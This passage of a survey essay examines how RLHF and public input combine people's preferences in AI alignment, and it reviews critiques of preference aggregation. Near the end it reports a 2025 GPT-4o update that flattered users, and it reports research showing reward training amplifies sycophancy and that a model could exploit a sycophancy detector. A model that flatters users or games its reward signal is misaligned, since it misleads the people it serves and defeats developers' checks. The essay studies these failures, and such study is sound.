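Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which this does harm. A company trains a chatbot to advise school pupils on applying to college. Most of its customers come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal programme for students with low incomes, so the chatbot learns from their choices to mention the grant less often. This saves most pupils a little reading, but a few may not find out how they could afford college. The paper proves that, even with unlimited data, no method can always work out from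 such pairwise choices alone which answer brings the greatest average benefit. If people's tastes vary in the same random way for every answer, the Borda order matches the order of average benefit, but that condition does not hold in the Pell Grant example. The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences.

### Small decisions that change the winner

In the assisted dying example, the refusal is nobody's favourite answer, but including it changes the result. If annotators had compared only A and B, A would have won by 60 per cent to 40.

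Near-copies can also change the result. Language models often produce the same answer in slightly different words. Suppose the sample contains four versions of A that people like equally well, plus B and C. Each version of A now wins 2.7 of its five comparisons on average, while B wins 2.6, so A ranks first even though nobody's opinion has changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that have many near-copies, but it requires someone to define when two answers count as nearly the same.

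Even routine data cleaning can change the voting rule. Many developers ask several annotators about each pair and keep only the majority's choice, treating the rest as noise. This replaces the Borda count with a rule that ranks options by how many majority contests they win. In the example, A would then beat both rivals and get the highest score.

The Borda theorem also assumes that each answer's score can be set independently of the others. A real reward model uses the same network to score every answer, so improving the fit for one pair can worsen it for another. Researchers have proved that, as a result, some reward models will rank one answer below another even though every annotator prefers the first, an error that any ordinary voting rule would avoid.

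### Asking the public for principles

An alternative is to ask people what rules a model should follow. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares answers using a list of written principles called a constitution, and its comparisons replace many of those made by humans. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that this makes the values in a model easier for the public to understand and debate, because anyone can read the principles, while the choices of thousands of annotators are opaque.

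Anthropic wrote its first constitution itself, then worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to ask the public to write one, as Huang, Liao and colleagues describe in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). The researchers recruited 1,002 adults in the United States, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region, and left out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on each other's statements, and could add their own after casting 30 votes. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they considered beyond a constitution's reach, such as a demand that the AI report crimes.

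The software sorted the voters into two groups with different patterns of opinion, one nearly twice as large as the other. It then scored each statement by multiplying the share of each group that agreed with it. If 98 per cent of the larger group and 50 per cent of the smaller one agree with a statement, it scores 0.49. If 80 per cent of each group agree, it scores 0.64, although slightly fewer people agree overall. The researchers kept the top statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest qualifying score was about 0.72, which a statement would get if roughly 85 per cent of each group agreed with it.

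This gives a large minority something close to a veto, but only if the software identifies it as a group. People who make up 5 per cent of each group can lose every vote. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* is therefore right to call the process a kind of majority rule, though the majorities have to be broad.

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution were also in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on serving people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two did about equally well in tests of language, mathematics and helpfulness, and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. Human raters found a small difference in harmlessness, apparently in favour of the model with Anthropic's constitution. The difference, equivalent to winning about 53 comparisons in 100,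 was only just statistically significant.

More surprisingly, the public's model gave answers that matched Americans' political opinions slightly less closely, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to take sides, as the public's principles required. People evidently wanted an impartial AI, and a developer who trained a model to answer as the average American does would have missed this.

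The participants had no say in what the model should do when principles such as being as helpful as possible and avoiding harm conflict, and the researchers left that to the model. The researchers also had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how well such models follow a specific principle.

In 2023, OpenAI gave ten outside teams 100,000 dollars each to try out democratic ways of setting rules for AI. The company also publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. When it announced a revised version in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* in February 2025, it had already been running pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reported on a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world. They largely agreed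 with the Model Spec, and OpenAI changed parts of it where they disagreed. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it was still investing in this kind of feedback.

This gives the public limited influence. People who review a company's draft can correct it, but the company has already decided which subjects the draft covers. OpenAI also chooses which objections to act on, whereas Collective Constitutional AI used a formula to select principles.

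### The Habermas Machine

The most elaborate attempt to collect people's reasons was an experiment at Google DeepMind, which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues published in *Science* in October 2024. More than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom took part in small groups. The researchers named their software the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher whose ideas about public argument had also influenced ORAKEL.

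Each member of a group wrote an opinion on a public question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted possible group statements. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the predicted rankings to find the most widely acceptable draft. The members then criticised the group's statement in writing, and the software revised it. Members preferred the software's statements to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. Their opinions also tended to move closer together.

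A preference of 56 to 44 is modest, but a mediator that works about as well as a person and can serve thousands of groups at once would be useful. The experiment also shows that a voting rule is still needed after reasons are collected, since the software had to choose among drafts. Members read and criticised a summary instead of arguing with each other directly, so someone with a weak argument never had to answer another member's question about it.

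Halpern and colleagues distinguish using AI to help people reach collective decisions, as here, from using voting theory to train AI. A developer could combine the two by training a model on statements that groups had agreed on with AI's help.

| Method | What people supply | What combines it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | Choices between answers | The formula for fitting the reward model |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Principles, and votes on them | A formula that favours agreement between groups |
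| OpenAI's public input | Views on model behaviour and on rules | OpenAI's own judgement |
| Habermas Machine | Written opinions and criticisms | A language model and a voting rule |

### Other ways to combine the same choices

In 2024 Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued that social choice theory should guide how developers handle diverse feedback, including whom to ask and how to combine the answers. Researchers have since proposed many alternatives to ordinary pooling, some of which would give quite different results in the assisted dying example.

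| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary pooling | B has the highest score |
| Keeping only the majority's choice for each pair | A has the highest score |
| Nash learning | The model always gives A |
| One model for each group, used in proportion to its size | The model gives A 60% of the time and B 40% |
| Personalisation | Each person gets their own favourite |

Nash learning does not use scores. It aims for a model whose answers people would choose over any other model's at least half the time, on average. If the majority's preferences form a cycle, as they did for the three councillors, the model varies its answers, recommending the clinic, the school and the road a third of the time each. If one answer beats all the others, the model always gives that answer, so in the example 40 per cent of people would always get the one they like least. Even so, among methods that use only anonymous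 pairwise choices, Nash learning provably has essentially the smallest possible worst-case loss of average benefit.

Personalisation can probably please everybody when the question is about recipes, but it doesn't help when the answer affects other people, such as when one user wants assistance in harassing another. Halpern and colleagues also mention the risk that personalisation will narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe.

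Siththaranjan and colleagues suggested that developers should at least detect disagreement. Their reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores, which is wide when people's judgements conflict. They tested it on data in which some comparisons were about helpfulness and others about harmlessness, without labelling which were which. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25 per cent of the requests that other researchers had designed to trick chatbots. Theirs did so for 13 per cent when they used the bottom of each answer's range as its score. Its accuracy at recognising helpful answers fell from 68 per cent to 66.

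Collecting more than one choice from each annotator would also help. If each annotator makes only one anonymous choice, a population that hardly cares looks the same as one that is bitterly and evenly divided. Under some conditions, two choices per person are enough to tell these populations apart, if the developer records which choices came from the same person.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) studied how pooling annotators' preferences affects each individual. They assume that how much a person likes an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features, and that users ask the same mix of questions as the annotators saw. They consider a model that picks between two answers with the probabilities the reward model predicts, which is less extreme than always picking the higher-scoring answer. Such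 a model has the same average effect on each person as drawing an annotator at random for each question and following that annotator's choice.

This agrees with the Borda result. Given random pairs of the three answers about assisted dying, both the model and the random annotator would pick A 40 per cent of the time, B 47 per cent and C 13 per cent. A lottery among annotators gives everyone in the pool a chance to decide and people outside it none. A group that makes up 5 per cent of the pool decides 5 per cent of the time, however much is at stake for its members.

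The researchers applied their method to choices that 2,387 people had made between chatbot answers. Ordinary pooling of these choices left some people worse off than if the model had picked its answers at random. The researchers then maximised the average benefit while guaranteeing everyone a chosen minimum. This protected the people who had lost most, but raising the minimum lowered the average, largely because a few people's preferences conflicted with those of most others. These results depend on describing each answer by only 15 features, which the researchers do not claim is enough in practice.

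### The case for an explicit rule

Defenders of social choice in alignment start from the fact that people disagree. Even 40 contractors with the same instructions disagreed on about a quarter of comparisons, and a model's hundreds of millions of users will disagree much more deeply. Whatever the model does, including refusing to answer, will suit some people better than others.

They add that some rule is therefore always in use. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, observe that many machine learning systems already combine people's preferences in this way, often without anyone examining the values involved. A developer who fits a reward model without choosing a voting rule has in effect chosen something close to the Borda count. Dropping the comparisons on which annotators disagree is a decision to ignore those disagreements, and letting the company's staff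 write all the principles gives everybody else's preferences a weight of zero. Arrow's theorem applies to hidden rules too, so it is not a reason to avoid explicit ones.

The last argument for explicit rules is that people can examine them before they harm anyone. Once researchers had shown that pooling follows the Borda count, they could use two centuries of work on its faults to predict that near-copies would distort the results, and look for a remedy. A critic of Collective Constitutional AI can recalculate its results with a different formula because the researchers published the votes. Wojtowicz and colleagues concede that minimums and weights give power to whoever sets them, but point out that choosing annotators for RLHF already sets weights, and that stating them openly makes them "explicit and contestable".

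This is a strong argument against the view that a developer can stay neutral by leaving the matter to the data. It is also at least a partial answer to the complaint that voting rules neglect minorities, because a rule can include protection for them.

But a model might not follow the rule that its developer announces. The theorems assume perfect training, and real reward models can violate even a unanimous preference. Outsiders therefore need to test how the model behaves. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, argue that the usual tests do this poorly because averaging over people hides disagreement. They wrote 91 requests that involved conflicting goals, legitimate disagreement or missing information, and gave them to four models. Only 13.7 per cent of the answers recognised the difficulty and dealt with it suitably. The set is small and artificial, but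 many of the failed answers would have looked helpful or safe in an ordinary test.

Letting users examine a rule does not necessarily let them change it. A user who learns that a chatbot follows the Borda count, and objects, can write to the company or use another product. Wojtowicz and colleagues say that who should set the rule is a question of governance, and they leave it open.

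## Objections to preference aggregation within AI research, 2020 to 2026

If preferences are the wrong thing to combine, a better rule for combining them will help little. In 2020 the philosopher Iason Gabriel argued that AI needed fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse. A model that acts on the sum of what people want may not follow any such principles. Later critics with similar doubts proposed alternatives. Some would change what developers ask people, and others would build new institutions around AI or limit its use in existing ones.

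### Four assumptions about preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject four assumptions that they think dominate the field:

- People act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences, and a number attached to each outcome can represent those preferences.
- A rational agent maximises expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by how likely each outcome is, and developers should design and analyse AI systems by this standard.
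- To align an AI system with one person is to make it satisfy that person's preferences.
- To align it with many people is to make it satisfy their combined preferences.

Reward models depend on the first assumption because developers fit them with the Bradley–Terry formula, which assumes that people usually choose the option they value more. A more general version adds a parameter for how reliably they do so.

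The formula allows only for random mistakes, but many human mistakes are systematic. For example, people think better of a treatment when they hear that 90 per cent of patients survive than when they hear that 10 per cent die. Hiring more annotators would not average this out. As Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018, behaviour alone also cannot show what someone is aiming at. A chess player's moves fit the theory that she wants to lose and is very bad at losing just as well as the theory that she wants to win and plays well.

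Giving each option a single number also implies that people can compare any two options. Someone torn between becoming a nurse or a violinist may rank neither above the other. If the two careers were exactly equal in value, an extra £100 a year for nurses would decide the choice, but it usually doesn't. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore suggest models that can leave some options unranked. They also deny that a rational agent needs one consistent ranking of everything. For example, a translation program can have coherent preferences about translations and none about anything else.

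"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" (2024) proposes aligning an AI system with standards that fit its social role, rather than with preferences. Suppose a pupil asks a tutoring program for the answer to her homework. She would prefer to be given it, but a program that met the standard for a good tutor might give her a hint instead. Everyone with a stake in the system would negotiate the standard, so pupils, parents and teachers could agree on how a tutor should behave without agreeing about religion or politics. There would be many AI systems with different standards, and none would need to serve the preferences of all humanity.

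In practice, annotators would judge whether an answer meets a stated standard, not whether they like it better than another. Google DeepMind tried this part in 2022, in work that Coyne discusses, by asking annotators whether a chatbot had broken particular rules, such as one against offering financial advice. The closest thing to the negotiation is Collective Constitutional AI, but its participants voted on principles for a general chatbot and did not bargain over a particular role.

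The proposal works best where a profession already has a good idea of what good work is. A general-purpose assistant has no such tradition. Even for a tutor, parents who disagree about sex education will disagree about what the standard should say, and if bargaining fails, they will need a vote or somebody with the authority to decide. Aggregation would then return in the choice of rules. That is still an improvement, because people can debate a rule in advance and write it to protect someone who is absent from the debate.

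### Rules that run out

In 2025 Karolina Stańczak and colleagues compared a developer's instructions to an incomplete contract, because neither can specify what to do in every situation. When a contract between people leaves something out, they can fall back on custom, professional norms and the courts. Stańczak and colleagues suggested that developers borrow from these "societal alignment frameworks", including social norms, economic incentives and contracts, and let more people help decide what a model should do when its instructions don't cover a situation. Their paper collects promising ideas but does not test any one system.

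Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, and her colleagues have worked out a more detailed proposal, which starts from a theory of how communities keep order. Most people avoid behaviour that others will punish, usually by criticising the offender or refusing to deal with them. This works only if people punish the same things, so they need a shared source that classifies behaviour as acceptable or not. A small band of hunter-gatherers can classify behaviour by talking, but a large society needs courts and legislatures, whose decisions change.

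A model's training data does not include later rulings, so Hadfield wants AI systems to have "normative competence", the ability to notice social sanctions, work out which behaviour caused them and adjust. In one of the group's examples, an AI agent chooses suppliers for a large retailer, and a local official urges it to drop one who opposed the official's re-election. The agent cannot work out what to do from data on which products customers like, and a general instruction to respect democracy would leave many harder cases unresolved.

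Hadfield and her colleagues propose that a trade association or a government set up a "model specification institution". Its members, chosen by a democratic procedure rather than by AI companies, would write a standard and produce examples and reward models for training. The institution would also answer agents' questions as they arose, either by asking a jury or by predicting what the jury would say and regularly checking the predictions against real verdicts.

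The group proposes separate measures of competence and compliance. An agent is competent if, across the communities it might enter, it does nearly as well as an agent that already knows the local rules. Perfect competence may be impossible, because an agent can discover some rules only by breaking them. Compliance depends on how many forbidden things an agent does, whether or not anyone punishes it. The measures are separate because an agent that predicts punishment very well could also be good at breaking rules without getting caught.

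Simpler institutions of this kind already exist online, such as the authorities that certify websites and the registries that help platforms block known images of child abuse. The new institution, which is still a proposal, would be more like a court than preference data is, because it would issue rulings and could change them. But an agent's competence at learning norms would be just as useful in a dictatorship, where it could learn that employers are supposed to dismiss dissidents. Hadfield and her colleagues therefore want the community to control the institution. That control has to come from politics, because no skill of the agent's can supply it.

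They also want AI agents to help enforce the rules, for example by refusing to trade with firms that ignore court orders. This is risky because thousands of agents that consult the same service could cut off a supplier in an afternoon over a ruling that a higher court later overturns. When people boycott a firm, some hear about it late and others disagree, which gives the firm time to defend itself. The service would need a way to delay enforcement during an appeal.

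### When the institution's own goal is wrong

An AI system can follow an institution's rules perfectly and still do harm if the institution is pursuing the wrong thing. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a social media user who wants meaningful connection. The recommendation software records this as engagement, the company reports it as daily active users, and investors see quarterly revenue. Everyone may hit their targets without the user finding that connection. The paper proposes full-stack alignment, which means simultaneously aligning AI systems and the institutions around them with what people value.

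The paper attributes part of the problem to how institutions record values. Preference data can show that someone puts a career before relationships, but not whether the reason is ambition or pressure from others. Amartya Sen similarly criticized inferring people's welfare from their choices. If one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the reverse, the data make this look like a difference of taste, although each group has reasons that the other could answer. Written principles do better, but Edelman and colleagues think they are too loose. Political slogans can take them over, and an AI moderator that follows a rule against slurs may ban members of a minority who use one about themselves.

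They propose "thick models of value", which would record what a value is for and how it relates to other values. If a user asked for help with her health, an assistant might learn that she wants vitality and joy, and stop planning for the longest possible life. The paper describes such models as still mostly theoretical. In an early trial in 2024, three of its contributors had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about what matters when giving advice on divisive subjects such as abortion. Participants then judged which of the resulting values were wiser in a given situation, and nearly nine in ten felt the process had represented them well. The method still had to combine their judgements, but asking which values were wiser was better than asking which answer they liked.

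To decide what counts as a value, rather than an addiction or a passing fad, Edelman and colleagues ask what "most people would recognize" as legitimate. This test favours the majority. A man who has spent ten years mastering one video game may have a craft or a compulsion, and people who have never played it are poorly placed to judge which. The test could therefore exclude something a person sincerely cares about. This is a problem for the paper's comparison of its constraints to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without choosing what anyone says, because the strings of words a grammar excludes are ones that hardly anyone wants to use.

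A richer description of values also does not change incentives. A company that knows its users want friendship may still earn more when they scroll. The paper does argue that institutions should change, but that would require regulators or the company's owners to accept lower revenue.

### The charge of reducing society to individuals

In *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics*, Sarkar and Faik (2026) argue that even socially minded alignment research tends to reduce society to individuals. Stańczak and colleagues, they say, treat fitting AI into institutions as a problem between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who may have other incentives. They make the same criticism of Joel Leibo and colleagues, who explain how AI could adapt to different social norms through sanctions on individuals.

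In Sarkar and Faik's view, such models leave out how people come to have their values. An annotator who prefers a strict tutor to a friendly one may have learned this at school, in a teaching job or from the company's guidelines. Sarkar and Faik borrow a theory from organisation studies, which holds that the family, community, religion, state, market, profession and corporation each supply their own ideas of what is reasonable and who may decide. They use it to examine which of these ideas guide a company's choice of annotators, instructions and principles.

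Sarkar and Faik also call a company's reasoning a "hybrid" of different ideas if affected communities really shape its decisions, but say it has "hijacked" the language of community if it talks about community while deciding everything on commercial grounds. An auditor could use this distinction to examine a public consultation about AI. But one technique they suggest is counting telling phrases in company documents, such as "value for money" for the market, and a company that had hijacked the language of community would easily pass that test. Interviews and records of what the company did with the public's answers would be better evidence. So far Sarkar and Faik have applied their method to a brief example, an AI tutoring system.

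The charge of reduction is partly fair. Hadfield's theory also starts from individuals who pursue their own interests, and it better explains why people obey a rule than why they came to think it just. But it is reasonable to explain institutions through individuals, because a court order has no effect unless particular police officers and clerks act on it, as Hadfield and her colleagues emphasise. The mistake is to treat people's values as fixed before the institution does anything. *Full-Stack Alignment*, to which Sarkar was a main contributor, tries to avoid this by modelling shared norms and how values change.

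Developers who accepted Sarkar and Faik's whole argument would understand their own decisions better, but they would still have to decide whose judgements to collect. Sarkar and Faik offer a way to examine that choice but do not recommend whose judgements to use.

### What annotators are for

Coyne's proposal builds on his distinction between annotators who extend the designers' views, those who provide evidence and those who have authority of their own. Each role calls for a different procedure. Developers could adopt the proposal without waiting for new institutions.

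| Role of annotators | Whom to choose | A suitable question | How to check the work | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' views | People who judge as the designers do | Which answer best fits company policy? | Compare it with the designers' own answers | As error, so a majority is usually enough |
| Give evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | Given what you know, is this true? | See whether annotators agree | As error, so a majority is usually enough |
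| Give evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Not by agreement or an answer key | As information, so keep the percentages |
| Exercise authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to say this? | Not by agreement or an answer key | By a fair rule, which needs a moral argument |

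InstructGPT belongs in the first row, since its researchers screened annotators partly for agreement with their own judgments and wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. In a 2022 study, Anthropic's researchers mostly let annotators decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, which Coyne interprets as a search for evidence. "Jury learning", also from 2022, comes closest to giving annotators authority. It models each annotator separately, but the developer chooses which groups decide whether a comment is toxic, and in what proportions, whereas no court would let one party choose the jury alone.

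Problems arise when a company mixes the procedures. For example, a company that wants to know what a community finds offensive will instead learn what its own staff find offensive if it dismisses annotators who disagree with them. Annotators may also be unsure what their job is. InstructGPT's annotators were told to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which left open whether to apply the company's standards, the public's or their own. Coyne is most worried about companies that say the public has authority but keep control themselves, because the public then appears to share the blame for decisions it did not make.

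Coyne recommends separate procedures for separate questions. Designers could decide a chatbot's tone of voice, experts could check medication doses, a survey could establish what a community finds offensive, and a representative group could decide when the chatbot should take a stance on political controversies. Some developers already separate a few of these judgements, and he cites research in which rating each quality separately worked better than one overall rating. Nobody has a settled way to combine the results. When politeness conflicts with accuracy, someone must decide how much each counts, and he proposes asking which of the same roles should govern that decision.

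His most awkward example is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 American presidential election or refuse to answer. He would let a representative group decide this, even though who won is a matter of fact. Such a group could reasonably decide which subjects a chatbot raises unprompted, but it has no authority to decide who won.

Even annotators with authority would have less power than the small legislature Coyne compares them to. They answer the questions put to them and, unlike a legislature, cannot choose their own subjects, summon witnesses or repeal their mistakes. If the developer can withdraw its consent as soon as it dislikes a result, the annotators are closer to advisers.

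### Two views of what institutions are

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi treat AI as a "social technology", a means of reorganising relations between people, as markets, bureaucracies and democracies are. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice is indirectly dealing with the many people whose writing it was trained on, much as someone who buys coffee deals with growers they will never meet. Farrell and Shalizi use Chicago's grain grades to show what information institutions discard.

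Farrell and Shalizi accept much of the view that institutions are information processors, but they call institutions forms of information processing "among other things". They argue against replacing bureaucracies with AI because officials at every level revise their goals as well as their methods, and constantly adjust to one another. No program can find the best answer before the officials have settled what they are trying to achieve.

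Farrell and Shalizi also warn that AI can miss what is unusual when making decisions, as it does when summarising public comments. A caseworker who meets a strange case may realise that she has misunderstood the policy, whereas a program sorts the case into an existing category, sometimes with great confidence. Better information may not make officials more honest. Chinese leaders have judged provincial officials by economic growth, and the officials have learned to manipulate the figures. If the leaders relied instead on reports written by a language model, officials could write documents to influence the model.

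Their practical proposal is that social scientists and computer scientists study these effects together, so there is no training method to test. Applying their approach to a reward model would mean asking which disagreements the score hides and who loses as a result. The approach is less useful for explaining why anyone should accept the outcome, because it deals more with power and lost information than with the right to decide.

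*How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2025) defines an institution as the shared norms of a whole field, such as law or medicine, and calls a particular court or hospital an organisation. Hartzog and Silbey argue that institutions need a purpose, a hierarchy of roles, expertise, independence and people who trust one another enough to disagree. In their account, institutions adapt because the people inside them argue, take risks and learn.

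The two law professors argue that AI damages all of this even when people use it as intended. Staff who hand skilled work to a machine lose the skill. Automated decisions remove the moments when someone might have objected. People who consult software instead of colleagues no longer build the relationships that make honest argument possible. They conclude that current AI systems are "a death sentence for civic institutions".

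Suppose a benefits office lets a program draft every decision and asks its caseworkers to approve the drafts. The decisions may be as good as before for a year or two, but after ten years, few caseworkers may be able to tell when a draft is wrong, and nobody will have argued over lunch about whether a rule is unfair. Comparing decisions from before and after the program was introduced would not reveal this loss until late. Replacing a committee with a program that accurately predicts its decisions raises the same problem, because the committee's members also learned from meeting.

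This is a good argument about one way of using AI, but another office might use a program to find missing documents, which would give its caseworkers more time to discuss hard cases. Hartzog and Silbey admit that institutions were slow and fragile before AI. They also quote Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson, who would allow AI in a bureaucracy if named people remain accountable, staff can check that it works, and it does not undermine the bureaucracy's legitimacy. Hartzog and Silbey reply that people under pressure to save time or money will weaken these safeguards. That often happens, but we need evidence of how often, and researchers could compare offices that keep the safeguards with offices that drop them. Until then, Schmitz and Bryson's conditions are a better guide to a particular office than a prediction that institutions are doomed.

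Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, praises the paper warmly but thinks its criticism applies to current approaches, not to every possible kind of AI. He wanted the word "generative" added to its title, but that would be too narrow because the paper also covers facial recognition and automated content moderation. It calls for rules to limit the spread of AI through institutions. These would restrict where anyone may use a model, however well its developer had combined people's preferences.

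### Who decides what people aspire to

Most of these critics want better ways to convey people's values to AI systems. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in the workshop paper *Position*, argue that many of those values should not be conveyed at all. Their main evidence is that people say they want honest and accurate AI but reward chatbots for agreeing with them, so models trained on approval learn to flatter. Kazeev and Phan want AI to follow people's aspirations instead of the preferences they reveal in the moment.

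They propose that AI should aim at competence within the limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Developers would treat these limits as a "floor" and would not relax them to serve other goals. A chatbot could write a persuasive sales pitch but could not invent a customer's testimonial. It could not tell a patient a comforting lie, even if the lie made her more likely to take her medicine. Within these limits, it could adapt to local customs and to reasonable disagreements, such as how much adults owe their parents.

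Under the plan, developers would score medical advice by patients' health and forecasts by whether they came true, and would rely less on raters' approval. AI companies already try to reduce flattery, so parts of the plan are in use, but the full scheme, in which the floor takes priority over preferences, is still a proposal. It is a strong proposal for questions with checkable answers, such as the right dose of a drug, because people's approval doesn't make a wrong answer correct.

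It is harder to say who would decide what people aspire to. Kazeev and Phan rely on goals that they think most people and AI researchers already accept, and they say the people who run benchmarks, audits and safety institutes already govern the floor in effect. They would publish each version with reasons and let anyone challenge it. This is more open than a hidden reward model, but the right to challenge the floor is much less useful if the people who wrote it also judge the challenges. The writers' own tastes could also influence it. Kazeev and Phan would let models adapt to local date formats but not to imperial units, which they call an offence against science and common sense. This is presumably a joke, but an equally confident committee could make such a rule seriously.

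One objection to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues is that a negotiation between people who accept bribery may end up endorsing bribery. This is true, but it is equally true of any committee that sets minimum standards.

Aspirations are also less distinct from preferences than the paper suggests. Much of the evidence that people aspire to honesty comes from what they say they value. The paper also cites evidence of the same kind that about 30 per cent of adults worldwide believe raising a child properly requires physical punishment. These people are stating what they think is right, not acting on a momentary impulse, so the distinction between aspirations and revealed preferences gives no reason to ignore their view.

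Kazeev and Phan reply that their floor rests on external benchmarks, such as facts and outcomes, rather than on anyone's preferences. But they expect it to stop AI from endorsing caste segregation, and competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness don't imply that people are equals. A chatbot could help a family find a husband of the same caste without lying or breaking a law. In a country that criminalises homosexuality, lawfulness might even conflict with equality. They answer that lawfulness means predictable and impartial rules, not obedience to every statute, but a state can apply a cruel law predictably. To rule out such cases, someone would have to add equality to the floor and defend it to people who do not aspire to it.

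## Which of the older criticisms apply to AI

Stafford Beer never installed his dials in Chilean homes, so his critics had to argue from the design. AI companies now collect ratings from chatbot users and train models on those ratings, which provides evidence about what such a system does in practice.

| Older criticism | Verdict for AI |
|---|---|
| A signal goes wrong once it steers decisions | Applies |
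| The system changes the preferences it measures | Applies in part |
| A sum of individuals is not a public | Applies in part |
| A bare signal carries no reasons | Applies in part |
| Nobody has settled who may choose the goal | Applies |
| Computers are too slow and data arrive too late | No longer applies, except to slow harms |
| Nobody could compute a plan for an economy | No longer applies, though Hayek's argument does |
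| The state will use the system to control people | Applies in part |

### Ratings that taught flattery

Campbell's law holds that people corrupt a number once decisions depend on it. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that turned out to flatter its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with users or praise them when it should not.

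OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, safe and in line with the Model Spec. For this update, it added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings may therefore have caused only part of the problem.

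Before the release, the automated tests looked good and a small group of users liked the new version. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' reactions. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

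Campbell's police officers knew they were improving a statistic, but most of ChatGPT's users probably rated answers honestly, since they had little reason not to. The distortion came from training, which makes answers that earn high ratings more common, including flattering ones. This is closer to Goodhart's experience with the money supply, where a measure could fail as a target without anyone cheating.

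The training formula shows how a slight bias can grow. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model agrees 20 per cent of the time before training. If the reward model scores agreement 0.5 higher than correction, training with β = 1 raises that share to 29 per cent. With β = 0.1, a much weaker penalty for drifting from the original model, it rises to 97 per cent. If correction scores 0.5 higher instead, training with β = 0.1 reduces the share to about 0.2 per cent.

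Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved a general version of this result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* and tested it on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question they generated 64 replies that accepted the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the replies that accepted the mistake a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies increased, the one they kept accepted the mistake more often on the questions where the reward models had favoured such replies, and less often on the rest.

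The reward models therefore favoured true answers on most questions, and stronger optimisation helped on those questions. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) also found that human choices favour agreeable answers only slightly, and often when the user is right. It measured a larger effect after training, when placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models. OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised more personalisation as part of the remedy, although this meant letting users adjust how ChatGPT behaves.

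More capable models may be less sycophantic, but the evidence conflicts. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes a comparison of 17 models in which larger size and reasoning training reduced sycophancy, while alignment training increased it. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier studies in which sycophancy rose with size.

They also propose subtracting points whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief, and prove that the right deduction stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the model's behaviour as little as possible. But the developer needs software that can recognise such answers, and a model trained to score well may learn to exploit that software's mistakes, which would make the detector another measure that becomes unreliable when used to guide training.

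Campbell recommended relying on people with other sources of information. OpenAI's expert testers were such people, but the company overruled them. It has since rightly promised to let their judgement block a release even when the metrics look good. User feedback was still useful, since OpenAI lists it among the signals that revealed the problem.

### People who change while the system measures them

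Norbert Wiener doubted that a community was quite the same after anthropologists had studied it, and Jon Elster argued that people adjust their wishes to what they think they can have. A chatbot talks with people whose ratings may train its successor, so it could change the preferences the successor is supposed to learn.

The most direct evidence comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They collected 2,000 posts in which people asked an online forum whether they were in the wrong in a dispute, and the community voted that they were. On average, 11 AI models told the writer they were not in the wrong in 51 per cent of the cases.

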